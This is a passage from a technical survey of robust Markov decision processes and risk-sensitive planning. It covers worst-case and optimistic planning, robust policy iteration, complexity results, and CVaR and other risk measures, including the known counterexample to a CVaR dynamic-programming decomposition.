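Replacing the minimum in the robust Bellman operator with a maximum gives optimistic planning. Probability now goes to the best next state first, as far as the bounds allow, so the action whose next states are worth 0, 5 and 10 has a value of $0.1\times0+0.2\times5+0.7\times10=8$ instead of 4.5. In the two-action example, the best cases are 6 for the familiar action and 9 for the unfamiliar one, so optimistic planning chooses the unfamiliar action.

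The optimistic value has two uses, although the agent may receive less. First, it and the worst-case value bound what the best policy for the true kernel can earn, provided that kernel is in the set. In the two-action example, the bounds are 5 and 9. Second, optimism leads a learning agent to try the actions it knows least about. If an unfamiliar action turns out badly, the new data lower its upper limit, and the agent stops choosing it. Optimism therefore suits an agent that can tolerate some failures while it learns, but worst-case planning is better for one that has to rely on its first choice.

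Software often computes both the worst-case and the best-case value. *IntervalMDP.jl* lets the user choose separately whether the agent and nature maximise or minimise. The algorithm in *Strategy Synthesis in Markov Decision Processes Under Limited Sampling Access* (2023) keeps a lower and an upper value for every state as it gathers data. After $k$ episodes it performs $k$ times as many update steps as there are states, so the calculation becomes more precise as the data grows.

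A single update in optimistic planning maximises over the distributions in the uncertainty set, while one in worst-case planning minimises over them, but the two problems are not equally difficult overall. An optimistic planner in effect chooses both the action and the distribution, so its problem is an ordinary MDP with more actions. Worst-case planning is a game in which the planner chooses the action and an opponent, called nature, chooses the distribution that is worst for the planner. In *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2025) make this game explicit by having each action lead to an extra state that belongs to nature, where nature's moves are the distributions in the uncertainty set.

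### Robust policy iteration

Policy iteration also works, but evaluating a policy takes more than solving one system of linear equations, because the worst transition kernel depends on the policy. Once the agent's policy is fixed, finding the worst kernel is itself an MDP, in which the actions are the allowed transition distributions and the goal is to minimise the agent's return. One way to evaluate the policy is to solve this MDP by ordinary policy iteration, choosing the worst distribution in each state instead of the best action.

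Another way is to solve a linear program, as Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, shows for sets defined by linear inequalities. The program looks for the largest values that satisfy

$$v(s)\ \le\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\big[r(s,\pi(s),s')+\gamma v(s')\big]\qquad\text{for every } s \text{ and every } p\in\mathcal P_{s,\pi(s)}.$$

This is an infinite list of constraints, but linear programming duality replaces it with a short finite one. After computing the worst-case values, the agent improves its policy as in ordinary policy iteration, except that it judges each switch by its worst case.

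The three-state example from Grand-Clément's notes illustrates robust policy iteration. Suppose action 1 leads to the good state with a probability between 0.4 and 0.7, action 2 does so with a probability between 0.5 and 0.55, and nature chooses the two probabilities separately. Action 1 is better at the midpoints. The algorithm starts with action 1 and $\gamma=0.9$. Nature picks 0.4, which makes the start state worth 1.89. Taking action 2 once and then returning to action 1 is worth 1.98 in the worst case, so the agent switches to action 2. The start state is then worth 2.37. Taking action 1 once and then returning to action 2 would be worth only 2.28, so the algorithm stops.

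No switch lowers the worst-case value in any state, and there are finitely many deterministic policies, so the algorithm must end. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues, 2026) proves a much better bound than the number of policies. Until the algorithm reaches an optimal policy, it permanently stops using at least one state-action pair every $L$ rounds, where $L$ is roughly $\log(1-\gamma)/\log\gamma$, or 22 for $\gamma=0.9$. A problem with 100 states and 5 actions therefore takes at most about 11,000 rounds at that discount factor. The bound holds for any closed uncertainty set, provided the agent can evaluate policies exactly.

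In their experiments, the algorithm needed far fewer rounds. On four standard benchmarks, including inventory management and machine replacement, the number of rounds stayed in the low double digits even with 256 states. They also built a fifth problem specifically to make the number of rounds grow in proportion to the number of states, and it did.

Evaluating the policy exactly in every round can waste computation while the policy is still poor. Modified policy iteration evaluates each policy only approximately before improving it. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) credits Kaufman and Schaefer (2013) with a robust version of this method.

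### Policy gradient methods

Policy gradient methods change the policy a little at a time. Suppose the policy is a table of probabilities $\pi(a\mid s)$. Each update first finds the worst kernel for the current policy. It then computes how the return under that kernel would respond to a change in each probability:

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial \pi(a\mid s)}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d(s)\,Q(s,a).$$

Here $d(s)$ is the discounted share of time the agent spends in state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is its expected return from taking action $a$ there and then following $\pi$. The method takes a small step in the direction of these derivatives and moves the result to the nearest table of valid probabilities. In the two-action example, a policy that takes the familiar action with probability $x$ has a worst-case value of $5x+3(1-x)=3+2x$, so every step raises $x$ until it reaches 1.

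In larger problems the worst-case value need not be a concave function of the policy, so a method that only moves uphill could get stuck at a local maximum. For an ordinary MDP this cannot happen if the starting distribution gives every state some probability. Several papers claimed the same for robust MDPs with any closed uncertainty set. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) disprove this in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* with an example that has three states, two actions and two possible transition kernels. Always taking the second action has a worst-case cost of 0.505, compared with 0.1 for always taking the first. Yet every small change to the worse policy raises its cost, so a method that starts there and takes small enough steps never leaves.

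The two kernels in that example tie nature's choices in different states together. For sa-rectangular sets, Kitamura and colleagues prove that the method works, again if every state can be the starting state. With these sets, the worst distribution for a state and action doesn't depend on how the policy mixes actions in that state, so the policy has a well-defined worst-case value for each action. The method needs at most on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ updates to come within $\epsilon$ of the optimum. By that bound, halving the error can take 16 times as many updates, whereas value iteration with $\gamma=0.9$ halves it in seven more sweeps.

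Other gradient methods have better rates. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) credits Wang and colleagues (2024) with linear convergence, which means that each update shrinks the shortfall from the optimum by a constant factor. That result assumes oracles, subroutines that return exact answers to the intermediate calculations, which an agent learning from samples does not have. The 2026 paper also proves a linear rate with oracles for its own continuous-time algorithm, and finds that without them the number of samples needed grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^2$.

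Gradient methods are therefore worth using for problems with too many states to sweep through, rather than for their speed on small ones. They can adjust policies that are not stored as tables, such as neural networks, but Kitamura and colleagues' guarantee applies only to tables.

### How hard it is to find the exact optimum

Value iteration gets close to the optimum quickly, but finding the exact optimum is harder. Exactness matters when the optimal value is small, because an error of 0.01 is then a large fraction of it. The usual standard for exact methods is a *strongly polynomial* algorithm, whose number of arithmetic operations is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions and does not depend on how many digits the probabilities have. Ye (2011) showed that policy iteration meets this standard for ordinary MDPs with a fixed discount factor. Four results from 2026 show how far his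 result extends to sa-rectangular robust MDPs.

| Uncertainty set for each state and action | Exact solution with a fixed discount factor |
|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ ball (limit on the largest single error) | Strongly polynomial |
| $L_1$ ball (limit on the total error) | Strongly polynomial |
| $L_p$ ball for a whole number $p\ge2$ | At least as hard as comparing sums of $p$-th roots |
| Any set defined by linear inequalities | Polynomial |

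Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues proved the first of these in January (*Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs*, 2026). A 2021 paper had stated a polynomial bound without proof, claiming it followed from a known result about games. It doesn't follow, because the known way of turning a robust MDP into such a game gives nature one move for each corner of the set, which can have exponentially many. The new proof relies partly on a theorem about sums of signed numbers. Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind, independently found a stronger version of that theorem shortly afterwards.

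Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues extended the result to $L_1$ balls and tightened the bound for $L_\infty$ balls. Their proof follows the policy iteration that nature uses to evaluate a policy. It ranks the next states by value and measures how much probability nature could still move towards the low-value states. The largest such gap, weighted by the value the agent would lose, must halve within a fixed number of rounds. Because the same greedy procedure produces all of nature's distributions, their entries have a simple form, and the gap can halve only a limited number of times before it reaches zero.

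The trouble with other values of $p$ is already visible for the Euclidean ball, $p=2$. If the ball has radius $d$ and is small enough that no probability reaches zero, nature's best choice gives

$$\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')\,v(s')\;-\;d\,\sqrt{\sum_{s'}\big(v(s')-\bar v\big)^2},$$

where $\bar v$ is the plain average of the values of the next states. With values 0, 5 and 10, equal estimated probabilities and a radius of 0.1, the worst case is $5-\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 4.29. A larger problem can add up many such roots. Deciding whether its value reaches a threshold then means deciding whether a sum of square roots does, and since 1976 nobody has found a polynomial algorithm for that. None of this prevents an agent from computing the value to as many decimal places as it needs. Meggendorfer and colleagues show that a single robust update takes polynomial time for $L_p$ balls too.

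The result for general linear inequalities comes from Pérez and covers intervals of any width. It is weaker than strongly polynomial because each round solves linear programs, for which no strongly polynomial algorithm is known. Pérez also considers the case where the discount factor is part of the input and may be arbitrarily close to 1. A linear program can still solve an ordinary MDP in polynomial time. For a robust MDP, evaluating a given policy remains polynomial, so one can quickly check whether the policy reaches a certain value. But a polynomial algorithm for finding the best policy would also solve parity games, a class of two-player games for which researchers have long sought a polynomial algorithm. In an *s-rectangular* set, nature's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in another, but its choices for the actions within a state can restrict one another. The best policy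 may then have to randomise, and the known upper bound on the problem's complexity is higher still.

### Large models without discounting

Many planning problems have no natural discount factor. The aim may be to reach a goal in as few steps as possible, or to maximise the average reward over an unlimited run. With $\gamma=1$ the contraction argument no longer applies. Value iteration from below still converges for a wide range of uncertainty sets, but it doesn't show how far the current values are from the true ones. Computing upper values as well would provide a stopping rule, but they can get stuck above the true values. For example, an agent may be in a state where it can either wait and receive nothing, or collect a reward of 1 and end the process. The state is worth 1, but if its upper value starts at 5, waiting appears to be worth 5 and updates never lower it.

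Meggendorfer and colleagues remove such traps by merging any group of states in which the agent can circulate indefinitely without reward, and deleting the moves that stay inside the group. The upper and lower values then converge to each other, and the algorithm can stop with a guarantee once the gap is small enough. This requires every distribution for a given state and action to allow the same next states, so that nature cannot remove a transition.

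Their solver also avoids building the game between agent and nature, which can be exponentially large, and instead recalculates nature's reply in each update. On a grid problem with 10,000 cells it took 6 seconds, whereas a program that builds the game had not finished after 15 minutes. The solver also handled robust versions of some standard models with more than a million states in under a minute. Running time does not depend on size alone, since a smaller communication protocol model, with 217,155 states, took 88 seconds. PRISM solved that model in 40 seconds, but it stops when the values barely change between sweeps, which can be too early.

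### Policies that tie in the worst case

The worst-case value of a policy reflects only its performance under the kernel that is worst for it. If the familiar action in the two-action example succeeded with a probability of exactly 0.3, both actions would have a worst-case value of 3, so a worst-case planner would rank them equally. Yet the unfamiliar action is never worse and earns three times as much under some kernels.

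Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use this kind of comparison to break ties. One policy *dominates* another if its return is at least as high under every kernel in the set and strictly higher under at least one. A policy is *best-effort* if no other policy dominates it. Abate and colleagues recommend choosing a best-effort policy from among those with the highest worst-case value, and they prove that such a policy always exists for sa-rectangular and s-rectangular sets.

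In their main example, the agent earns 1 for each step in a good state and 0 for each step in a bad state. From the bad state, action 1 reaches the good state with probability $\xi$ and action 2 with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ is between 0 and 0.5. From the good state, the agent returns to the bad state with probability 0.5. If $\xi=0$, an agent that starts in the bad state never leaves it, so every policy has a worst-case value of 0 from there. For any other $\xi$, action 2 is better. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\xi=0.5$, the value of the bad state is 6.2 under action 2 and 4.5 under action 1.

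Their algorithm narrows down the candidates in stages:

1. Find all policies with the highest worst-case value. If there is only one, it is best-effort.
2. Otherwise, run optimistic planning on those policies alone and keep the ones with the highest best-case value. If one is left, it is best-effort. Any policy that dominated it would have at least as high a worst case and at least as high a best case, and would therefore have survived both stages too.
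3. If several are left, compare how their returns change between the two extremes. Keep the actions whose return rises fastest as the kernel moves away from the worst case and, if there is still a tie, those whose return falls most slowly as it moves away from the best case.

Ordinary solvers break such ties arbitrarily. Abate and colleagues tested PRISM on a slippery grid where every move had two versions, one with a fixed probability of slipping and one with an interval whose upper end was that same probability. Both versions have the same worst-case value, but only the interval version is best-effort. PRISM chose it in 85 to 90 per cent of states when it was listed first in the model file, but in only 21 to 23 per cent when it was listed second. Adding the optimistic stage raised the figure to 100 per cent in every test. The extra stage increased the running time from about 2 seconds to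 4 on small grids, and by about a tenth on a grid with 10,000 states.

However, the method only breaks exact ties. If the familiar action succeeded with probability 0.301, its worst-case value would be 3.01, compared with 3 for the unfamiliar action, and the agent would choose it even though the unfamiliar action might be worth 9. Abate and colleagues suggest extending the comparison to policies whose worst-case value is close to the highest, but leave this to future work.

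## Risk-sensitive objectives for a known model

Worst-case planning protects an agent against a wrong transition kernel, but it evaluates a policy only by its expected return under each kernel in the uncertainty set, without accounting for how much returns vary by chance. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, notes that expected return suits a policy that will run many times, since good and bad runs average out. It suits a single decision less well. Rigter gives the example of an aggressive medical treatment that has the best outcome for most patients but harms a minority.

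Suppose the agent knows the kernel exactly, so that all remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. The return under a policy is then a random variable $X$ with a known distribution. A *risk measure* $\rho$ turns $X$ into one number, usually by giving bad outcomes extra weight, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest $\rho(X)$. The formulas below are for rewards, but some papers use costs instead, which reverses the signs.

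### The main risk measures

An agent chooses between a safe action that always yields 5 and a risky action that yields 10 with probability 0.90, 0 with probability 0.08 and −20 with probability 0.02. The risky action's expected payoff is 8.6. Every measure below assigns the safe action a value of 5, so the agent prefers the risky action only if its value is above 5.

A *variance penalty* subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. With the multiple one half, as in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026), the measure is

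$$\mathbb E[X]-\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(X).$$

The risky action has a variance of 24, so its value is −3.4. The variance counts unusually good outcomes as well as bad ones. A coin flip between 0 and 10 has a value of $5-12.5=-7.5$, so this agent prefers a certain 0, even though the coin flip never gives less than 0.

*Exponential utility* gives a return $x$ the utility $-e^{-\beta x}$, with $\beta>0$. The agent maximises expected utility, and large losses count heavily because the exponential grows so fast. The *entropic risk measure* converts the result back into units of reward:

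$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(X)=-\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{-\beta X}\big].$$

This approaches the expected return as $\beta$ approaches 0 and the worst possible return as $\beta$ grows. For small $\beta$ it is close to $\mathbb E[X]-\frac{\beta}{2}\operatorname{Var}(X)$. The risky action is worth 5.8 with $\beta=0.1$ and −12.2 with $\beta=0.5$.

*Value at risk* (VaR) at level $\lambda$ is the largest threshold that the return falls below with probability at most $\lambda$:

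$$\mathrm{VaR}_\lambda(X)=\sup\{z:\ \Pr[X<z]\le\lambda\}.$$

At level 0.05 the risky action has a VaR of 0, because its return is below 0 only 2 per cent of the time. VaR ignores the size of the loss in those cases, so it would still be 0 if the loss were 20,000. Another option is to fix the threshold and minimise the probability of a return below it. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, compare the two questions a farmer might ask: how likely is a harvest below two tons, and what harvest can I count on with 90 per cent confidence?

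*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level $\lambda$ is the average return over the worst fraction $\lambda$ of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\lambda(X)=\sup_z\Big\{z-\frac1\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[(z-X)_+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(z-X)_+$ is the shortfall below $z$, or zero if there is none. At level 0.05, the worst outcomes of the risky action consist of the 2 per cent that pay −20 and another 3 per cent that pay 0, so CVaR is $(0.02\times(-20)+0.03\times0)/0.05=-8$. Level 1 gives the expected return, and levels near 0 give the worst possible return.

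*Entropic value at risk* (EVaR) combines the entropic measure with a level:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\lambda(X)=\sup_{\beta>0}\Big\{\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(X)+\frac{\log\lambda}{\beta}\Big\}.$$

EVaR comes from Chernoff's bound, $\Pr[X\le z]\le e^{\beta z}\,\mathbb E[e^{-\beta X}]$. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\lambda$ and solving for $z$ gives the expression in braces, so EVaR is the best lower limit on VaR that the bound gives. It is never above CVaR. At level 0.05, the risky action has an EVaR of −16.3.

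### Coherence

In 1999 Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed a set of axioms for measuring financial risk. A *coherent* risk measure satisfies all four:

- **Monotonicity:** if $X\le Y$ in every outcome, then $\rho(X)\le\rho(Y)$.
- **Translation invariance:** a certain extra reward $c$ adds exactly $c$, so $\rho(X+c)=\rho(X)+c$.
- **Positive homogeneity:** $\rho(cX)=c\,\rho(X)$ for $c>0$, so the choice of currency makes no difference.
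- **Superadditivity:** $\rho(X+Y)\ge\rho(X)+\rho(Y)$, so holding two risks together is never worse than the sum of holding them separately.

| Measure | Value of the risky action | Monotone | Translation invariant | Homogeneous | Superadditive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean minus half the variance | −3.4 | no | yes | no | no |
| Entropic, $\beta=0.1$ | 5.8 | yes | yes | no | no |
| VaR, level 0.05 | 0 | yes | yes | yes | no |
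| CVaR, level 0.05 | −8 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| EVaR, level 0.05 | −16.3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

VaR fails the last axiom because it can miss individual risks that show up when they are pooled. Suppose each of two independent loans loses 100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise loses nothing. At level 0.05, each loan has a VaR of 0. The chance that at least one fails is 7.8 per cent, so the pair has a VaR of −100. CVaR is −80 for each loan and −103 for the pair, which is better than the separate total of −160 and correctly reflects the benefit of pooling.

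The entropic measure depends on the units of reward. With $\beta=0.1$, a coin flip between 0 and 10 is worth 3.80, so the agent prefers it to a certain 3. If all rewards double, the coin flip is worth 5.66 and the agent prefers the certain 6. Rescaling $\beta$ inversely with the rewards removes the problem. The measure does satisfy concavity, a weaker condition than coherence, which means that the value of a weighted average of two risks is at least the weighted average of their values. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) classifies it as concave but not coherent.

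CVaR is the most widely used coherent risk measure, partly because banking regulators have adopted it. Most work on risk in MDPs also concerns CVaR.

### Why the best policy may depend on history

The Bellman equation works for expected returns because an average of averages is the overall average. The agent can therefore summarise everything that follows a state in a single number, $v(s)$. Static VaR and CVaR, which apply once to the total return, lack this property.

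Suppose a first step gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability and leads to the same state either way. In that state, the agent chooses between a safe action that gives 4 and a gamble that gives 0 or 10 with equal probability. The agent aims to maximise the CVaR of its total undiscounted reward at level 0.6.

| After a first reward of 0 | After a first reward of 10 | CVaR at level 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
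| safe | safe | 5.67 |
| safe | gamble | 5.00 |
| gamble | gamble | 5.83 |
| gamble | safe | 6.50 |

The best policy gambles after a bad start and plays safe after a good one, even though the state is the same. The CVaR here is the average over the worst 60 per cent of runs, which include every run that began badly. Gambling is better for those runs because it has the higher average. Only the worst fifth of the runs that began well are included, so the gamble's bad result would lower the CVaR and its good result would not raise it.

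The best plan can also change once the agent has started. If it recalculated CVaR at level 0.6 after the first step, ignoring what it had already received, the gamble would be worth 1.67. It would then always play safe, which lowers the CVaR of the total return to 5.67. *Nested* risk measures apply the measure again at every step in this way. They have a Bellman equation, but they no longer optimise the risk of the total return.

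### Adding the reward so far to the state

One repair makes the relevant part of the history part of the state. In the formula for CVaR, fix the threshold $z$. Maximising CVaR then means minimising the expected shortfall of the total return below $z$. This is an ordinary expected-value problem, provided the agent knows how much it still needs to reach $z$. So the state becomes a pair $(s,b)$, where the budget $b$ starts at $z$ and changes after each reward $r$ to

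$$b'=\frac{b-r}{\gamma}.$$

Backward induction on these pairs finds the best policy for each starting budget. An outer search then picks the starting budget with the highest CVaR.

In the example, the best starting budget is 14. After a first reward of 0, the agent still needs 14, and the expected shortfall is 10 with the safe action and 9 with the gamble. After a first reward of 10, it needs 4, and the expected shortfall is 0 with the safe action and 2 with the gamble. Choosing the action with the smaller shortfall in each case gives an overall expected shortfall of 4.5, and $14-4.5/0.6=6.5$, as in the table.

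Bäuerle and Ott established this method for CVaR in 2011. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) proves a similar result for a family of static risk measures: the best policy needs no randomisation and uses only the current state and the accumulated cost from the history. The best threshold lies within the range of possible returns, which limits the outer search. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) relies on this when it applies the method to rewards learned from human judgements.

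The drawback is that the budget can turn even a small MDP into a large one, because it is a continuous variable whose range grows with the rewards and the length of the task. The search also has to be repeated for each risk level. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) discretises the budget into a grid, learns a value for each combination of state, budget and action, and then tries every budget on the grid as a starting point.

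Several policies can also tie for the highest CVaR. If the level in the example is 0.5 instead of 0.6, runs that begin with 10 no longer affect the result. The agent should gamble after a bad start, but after a good one either action gives a CVaR of 5, even though the gamble has a higher expected return. Rigter shows that such ties can occur and gives an algorithm that picks the tied policy with the highest expected return.

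### Adding a risk level to the state

Another repair keeps track of a risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1 whatever the rewards are. It rests on a result by Pflug and Pichler about how the worst runs divide among the next states. Suppose a fraction $\zeta(s')$ of the worst $\lambda$ of runs passes through $s'$, which has probability $p(s')$. Those runs then make up the worst $\lambda\zeta(s')/p(s')$ of all runs through $s'$. For a fixed policy with return $X$,

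$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\lambda(X)=\min_{\zeta}\ \sum_{s'}\zeta(s')\;\mathrm{CVaR}_{\lambda\zeta(s')/p(s')}\big(X\mid s'\big),$$

where $\zeta$ ranges over the distributions with $\lambda\zeta(s')\le p(s')$ for every $s'$. The minimum appears because CVaR is also a worst-case expectation over reweighted outcomes. In the earlier example, with the best policy, five sixths of the worst runs begin with 0, where the risk level becomes 1 and the average total is 5. The other sixth begin with 10, where the level becomes 0.2 and the total is 14. The weighted average is again 6.5.

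Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, turned this formula into an algorithm for finding the best policy. For each state $s$ and risk level $y$, it solves

$$V(s,y)=\max_a\ \min_{\zeta}\ \sum_{s'}\zeta(s')\Big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V\Big(s',\frac{y\,\zeta(s')}{P(s'\mid s,a)}\Big)\Big].$$

The operator on the right is a contraction, so value iteration converges. Since $y$ is continuous, the algorithm computes values at a limited number of levels and interpolates between them. Chow and colleagues stated as theorems that the solution is the highest achievable CVaR and that the interpolation error vanishes as the levels get closer together. A single run would also yield the best policy for every risk level.

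They tested the algorithm on a grid of 3,312 cells, in which a vehicle had to reach a goal without hitting any of 80 obstacles. They computed the policies on the original map and ran them on maps where each obstacle had an even chance of having moved by one cell. The policy with the highest expected value failed in more than 120 of 400 runs, while a CVaR policy at level 0.11 failed in 5. The CVaR policy's successful routes cost only 4 per cent more.

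### The counterexample

Pflug and Pichler's formula holds for a fixed policy. Finding the best policy requires minimising over splits $\zeta$ for each policy and then maximising over policies. The algorithm reverses part of this order by finding the best action in each later state for every risk level before it minimises over splits. The two orders give the same result if the problem has a *saddle point*, a policy and a split that are each the best reply to the other. Chow and colleagues' proof assumes without proof that one exists. Without a saddle point, the algorithm's value can be too high, because it lets the action depend on the split, whereas a real agent has one action for each history.

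*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows that the saddle point does not always exist. In its counterexample, the process starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability and ends after one action. State 2 always gives a reward of 10. In state 1, action A gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4, and action B gives 0. The objective is to maximise CVaR at level 0.5.

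With action B, the worst half of runs are those through state 1, so the CVaR is 0. With action A, the worst half consists of the runs that pay −50, with probability 0.2, and enough of the runs that pay 10 to make up the other 0.3. The CVaR is $(0.2\times(-50)+0.3\times10)/0.5=-14$. The best achievable value is therefore 0. The algorithm arrives at a different number, because it computes the following values for different splits:

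| Share of the worst runs assigned to state 1 | Action A | Action B | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The correct calculation takes the lowest value in each action's column, −14 and 0, and picks the higher, which is 0. The algorithm instead takes the lowest value in the last column, which is 4. The results differ because each action has a split that is bad for it, but no single split is bad for both. A finer grid of risk levels would not remove the error, which occurs even when the calculation is exact.

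A second example by Hau and colleagues shows that the algorithm can also choose the wrong action. With three actions and a risk level of 0.5, it computes a CVaR of 100 but selects one of two actions whose true CVaR is 0. The third action would give 50, but the algorithm doesn't choose it at any risk level. Raising one of the rewards can make the loss arbitrarily large, and similar failures can occur at every risk level strictly between 0 and 1.

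The result refuted optimality claims in several later papers that had built on the algorithm, and it affected an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. The low failure rate in the grid experiment still stands because it was measured by running the policies, but those policies are no longer guaranteed to have the highest CVaR.

### What still works

The formula remains correct for evaluating a fixed policy whose actions do not depend on the risk level, and Hau and colleagues give a new proof of this. Methods that include the reward accumulated so far in the state are also unaffected, because they don't use this formula.

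For VaR, a risk level in the state does give the best policy. Its formula takes a maximum over splits:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\lambda(X)=\sup_{\zeta}\ \min_{s'}\ \mathrm{VaR}_{\lambda\zeta(s')/p(s')}\big(X\mid s'\big).$$

Choosing the policy is also a maximisation, and two maximisations can be done in either order. Hau and colleagues corrected a detail in a similar method that Li, Zhong and Brandeau published in 2022. When a coin flip pays 0 or 1, every number from 0 to 1 is a median. The 2022 paper defined its objective as the lowest such number, but its recursion computes the highest.

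*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) uses favourable properties of VaR to speed up learning for CVaR. CVaR at level $\lambda$ equals the average of VaR over all levels below $\lambda$, so the method maximises a weighted sum of CVaR and this average. It considers only policies that depend on the current state alone, so it cannot find one that adjusts its risk-taking to the reward so far.

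Ni and Lai proposed a risk-level formula for EVaR in 2022, but Hau and colleagues found that it is wrong even for a fixed policy. If a state's reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability, EVaR at level 0.75 is 0.14, but the proposed formula gives 0.33. Hau and colleagues derived a correct formula for evaluating policies, but using it to choose a policy has the same problem as with CVaR.

### The source of the gap

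The counterexample left open whether a better algorithm could make the approach work. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, studied how the recursion evaluates a policy that chooses its action from the state and the risk level. They proved that the computed value is never below the policy's true CVaR and identified when it is higher.

The two agree only if one can assign a risk level to every history so that three conditions hold. The levels at the end must match the runs that are the worst, the levels must divide correctly among the next states at each step, and the policy must take the same actions at those levels as it took in the actual run. Policies whose actions don't depend on the risk level always meet the last condition, so the recursion evaluates them correctly.

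In Hau and colleagues' three-action example, the algorithm's policy takes the first action in state 1 if the risk level is above 0.5 and the second action otherwise. Starting from level 0.5, the algorithm keeps the level at 0.5 on reaching state 1, so the agent takes the second action. But with that action, the worst half of runs are exactly those through state 1, so the level there should have been 1, at which the policy would have taken the first action. No assignment of levels is consistent with the policy's actions, and no policy has the computed value of 100.

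The same example shows that no single policy is optimal for every starting risk level. The best action in state 1 is the second for a starting level of 0.25, the third for 0.5 and the first for 0.75. But all three starting levels lead to a risk level of exactly 0.5 in state 1, and a deterministic policy can take only one action for a given state and risk level. This problem arises whatever algorithm is used, so the approach loses one of its main attractions. Godbout and Durand recommend finding a policy for one chosen starting level at a time. They still see promise in using risk levels, because a variable between 0 and 1 is easier to divide into a grid than an accumulated reward. They leave open whether every policy has a version that the recursion evaluates correctly.

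### Why the entropic measure is an exception

The entropic measure needs no extra state variable because the exponential of a sum is a product. If the agent has already received $c$ and will receive $Y$ from now on, then

$$\mathbb E\big[e^{-\beta(c+Y)}\big]=e^{-\beta c}\,\mathbb E\big[e^{-\beta Y}\big].$$

The past multiplies the score of every action by the same factor, so it can't change which action is best. With $\beta=0.1$, the gamble in the earlier example is worth 3.80 and the safe action 4, whether the first reward was 0 or 10. For a task with $H$ steps and no discounting, this gives a Bellman equation:

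$$V_h(s)=\max_a\;-\frac1\beta\log\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{-\beta\,[\,r(s,a,s')+V_{h+1}(s')\,]}.$$

With discounting, $\beta$ has to be multiplied by $\gamma$ at each step, so the agent becomes less risk-averse about later rewards and its policy depends on time. Howard and Matheson introduced this approach to MDPs in 1972. Marthe and colleagues cite several proofs that no other such measure of the total return, apart from the expected return, has a recursion of this kind.

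Choosing $\beta$ is difficult. Someone who wants to limit the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, or the chance of a return below some threshold, has no direct way to translate this goal into a value of $\beta$. Marthe and colleagues avoid the choice by finding the best policies for all values of $\beta$. There are finitely many, since a small change in $\beta$ usually leaves the best policy unchanged. They call this list of policies the *optimality front*. The planner then evaluates each policy on the list by the original measure and keeps the best one.

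The DOLFIN algorithm works backwards from the last step and stores the full distribution of returns for each range of $\beta$. At each state, it uses the gap between the best and second-best actions to calculate how far $\beta$ can move before the best action could change, then skips that far ahead. Close to a change, it moves in small fixed steps. DOLFIN needed up to 15 times fewer evaluations than trying every value on a fine grid.

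They tested it on a shop that decides how much stock to order in each of ten periods under random demand. The front contained 20 policies. The table shows the results for three goals, with the best policy on the front chosen separately for each. The second row gives the results of optimising Chernoff's bound, which for VaR and CVaR means maximising EVaR.

| Method | Runs per million with a return of at most a quarter of the best mean | VaR at level 0.05 | CVaR at level 0.05 |
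|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy on the front | 12.6 | 37 | 32.54 |
| Optimising Chernoff's bound | 23.3 | 36 | 32.28 |
| Highest expected return | 111 | 36 | 31.45 |
| Nested risk measure | 1,540 | 35 | 30.00 |

Compared with the policy with the highest expected return, the front cut the chance of a very poor return to about a ninth but raised CVaR by only 3 per cent. The nested measure did worse on all three goals than ignoring risk.

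Marthe and colleagues also computed the lowest possible chance of a very poor return by adding the reward so far to the state. This chance is 0.63 per million runs, 20 times lower than policies on the front achieve. Those policies cannot respond to the reward so far, and doing so is valuable in this task because every period brings a large random profit or loss. Marthe and colleagues found that the difference can become negligible in tasks with few rewards, such as reaching a goal without falling off a cliff.

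## How risk aversion and worst-case planning are related

A risk-averse agent guards against unlucky outcomes under known transition probabilities, while a worst-case planner guards against having the wrong probabilities. The two problems can be mathematically equivalent because many risk measures equal the lowest expected return over a set of probability distributions, which is also how a robust MDP evaluates a policy. But the risk measure's set reflects how risk-averse the agent is, and the robust MDP's set reflects uncertainty about the transition probabilities, so the two approaches can lead to different policies.

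### Risk measures as worst cases

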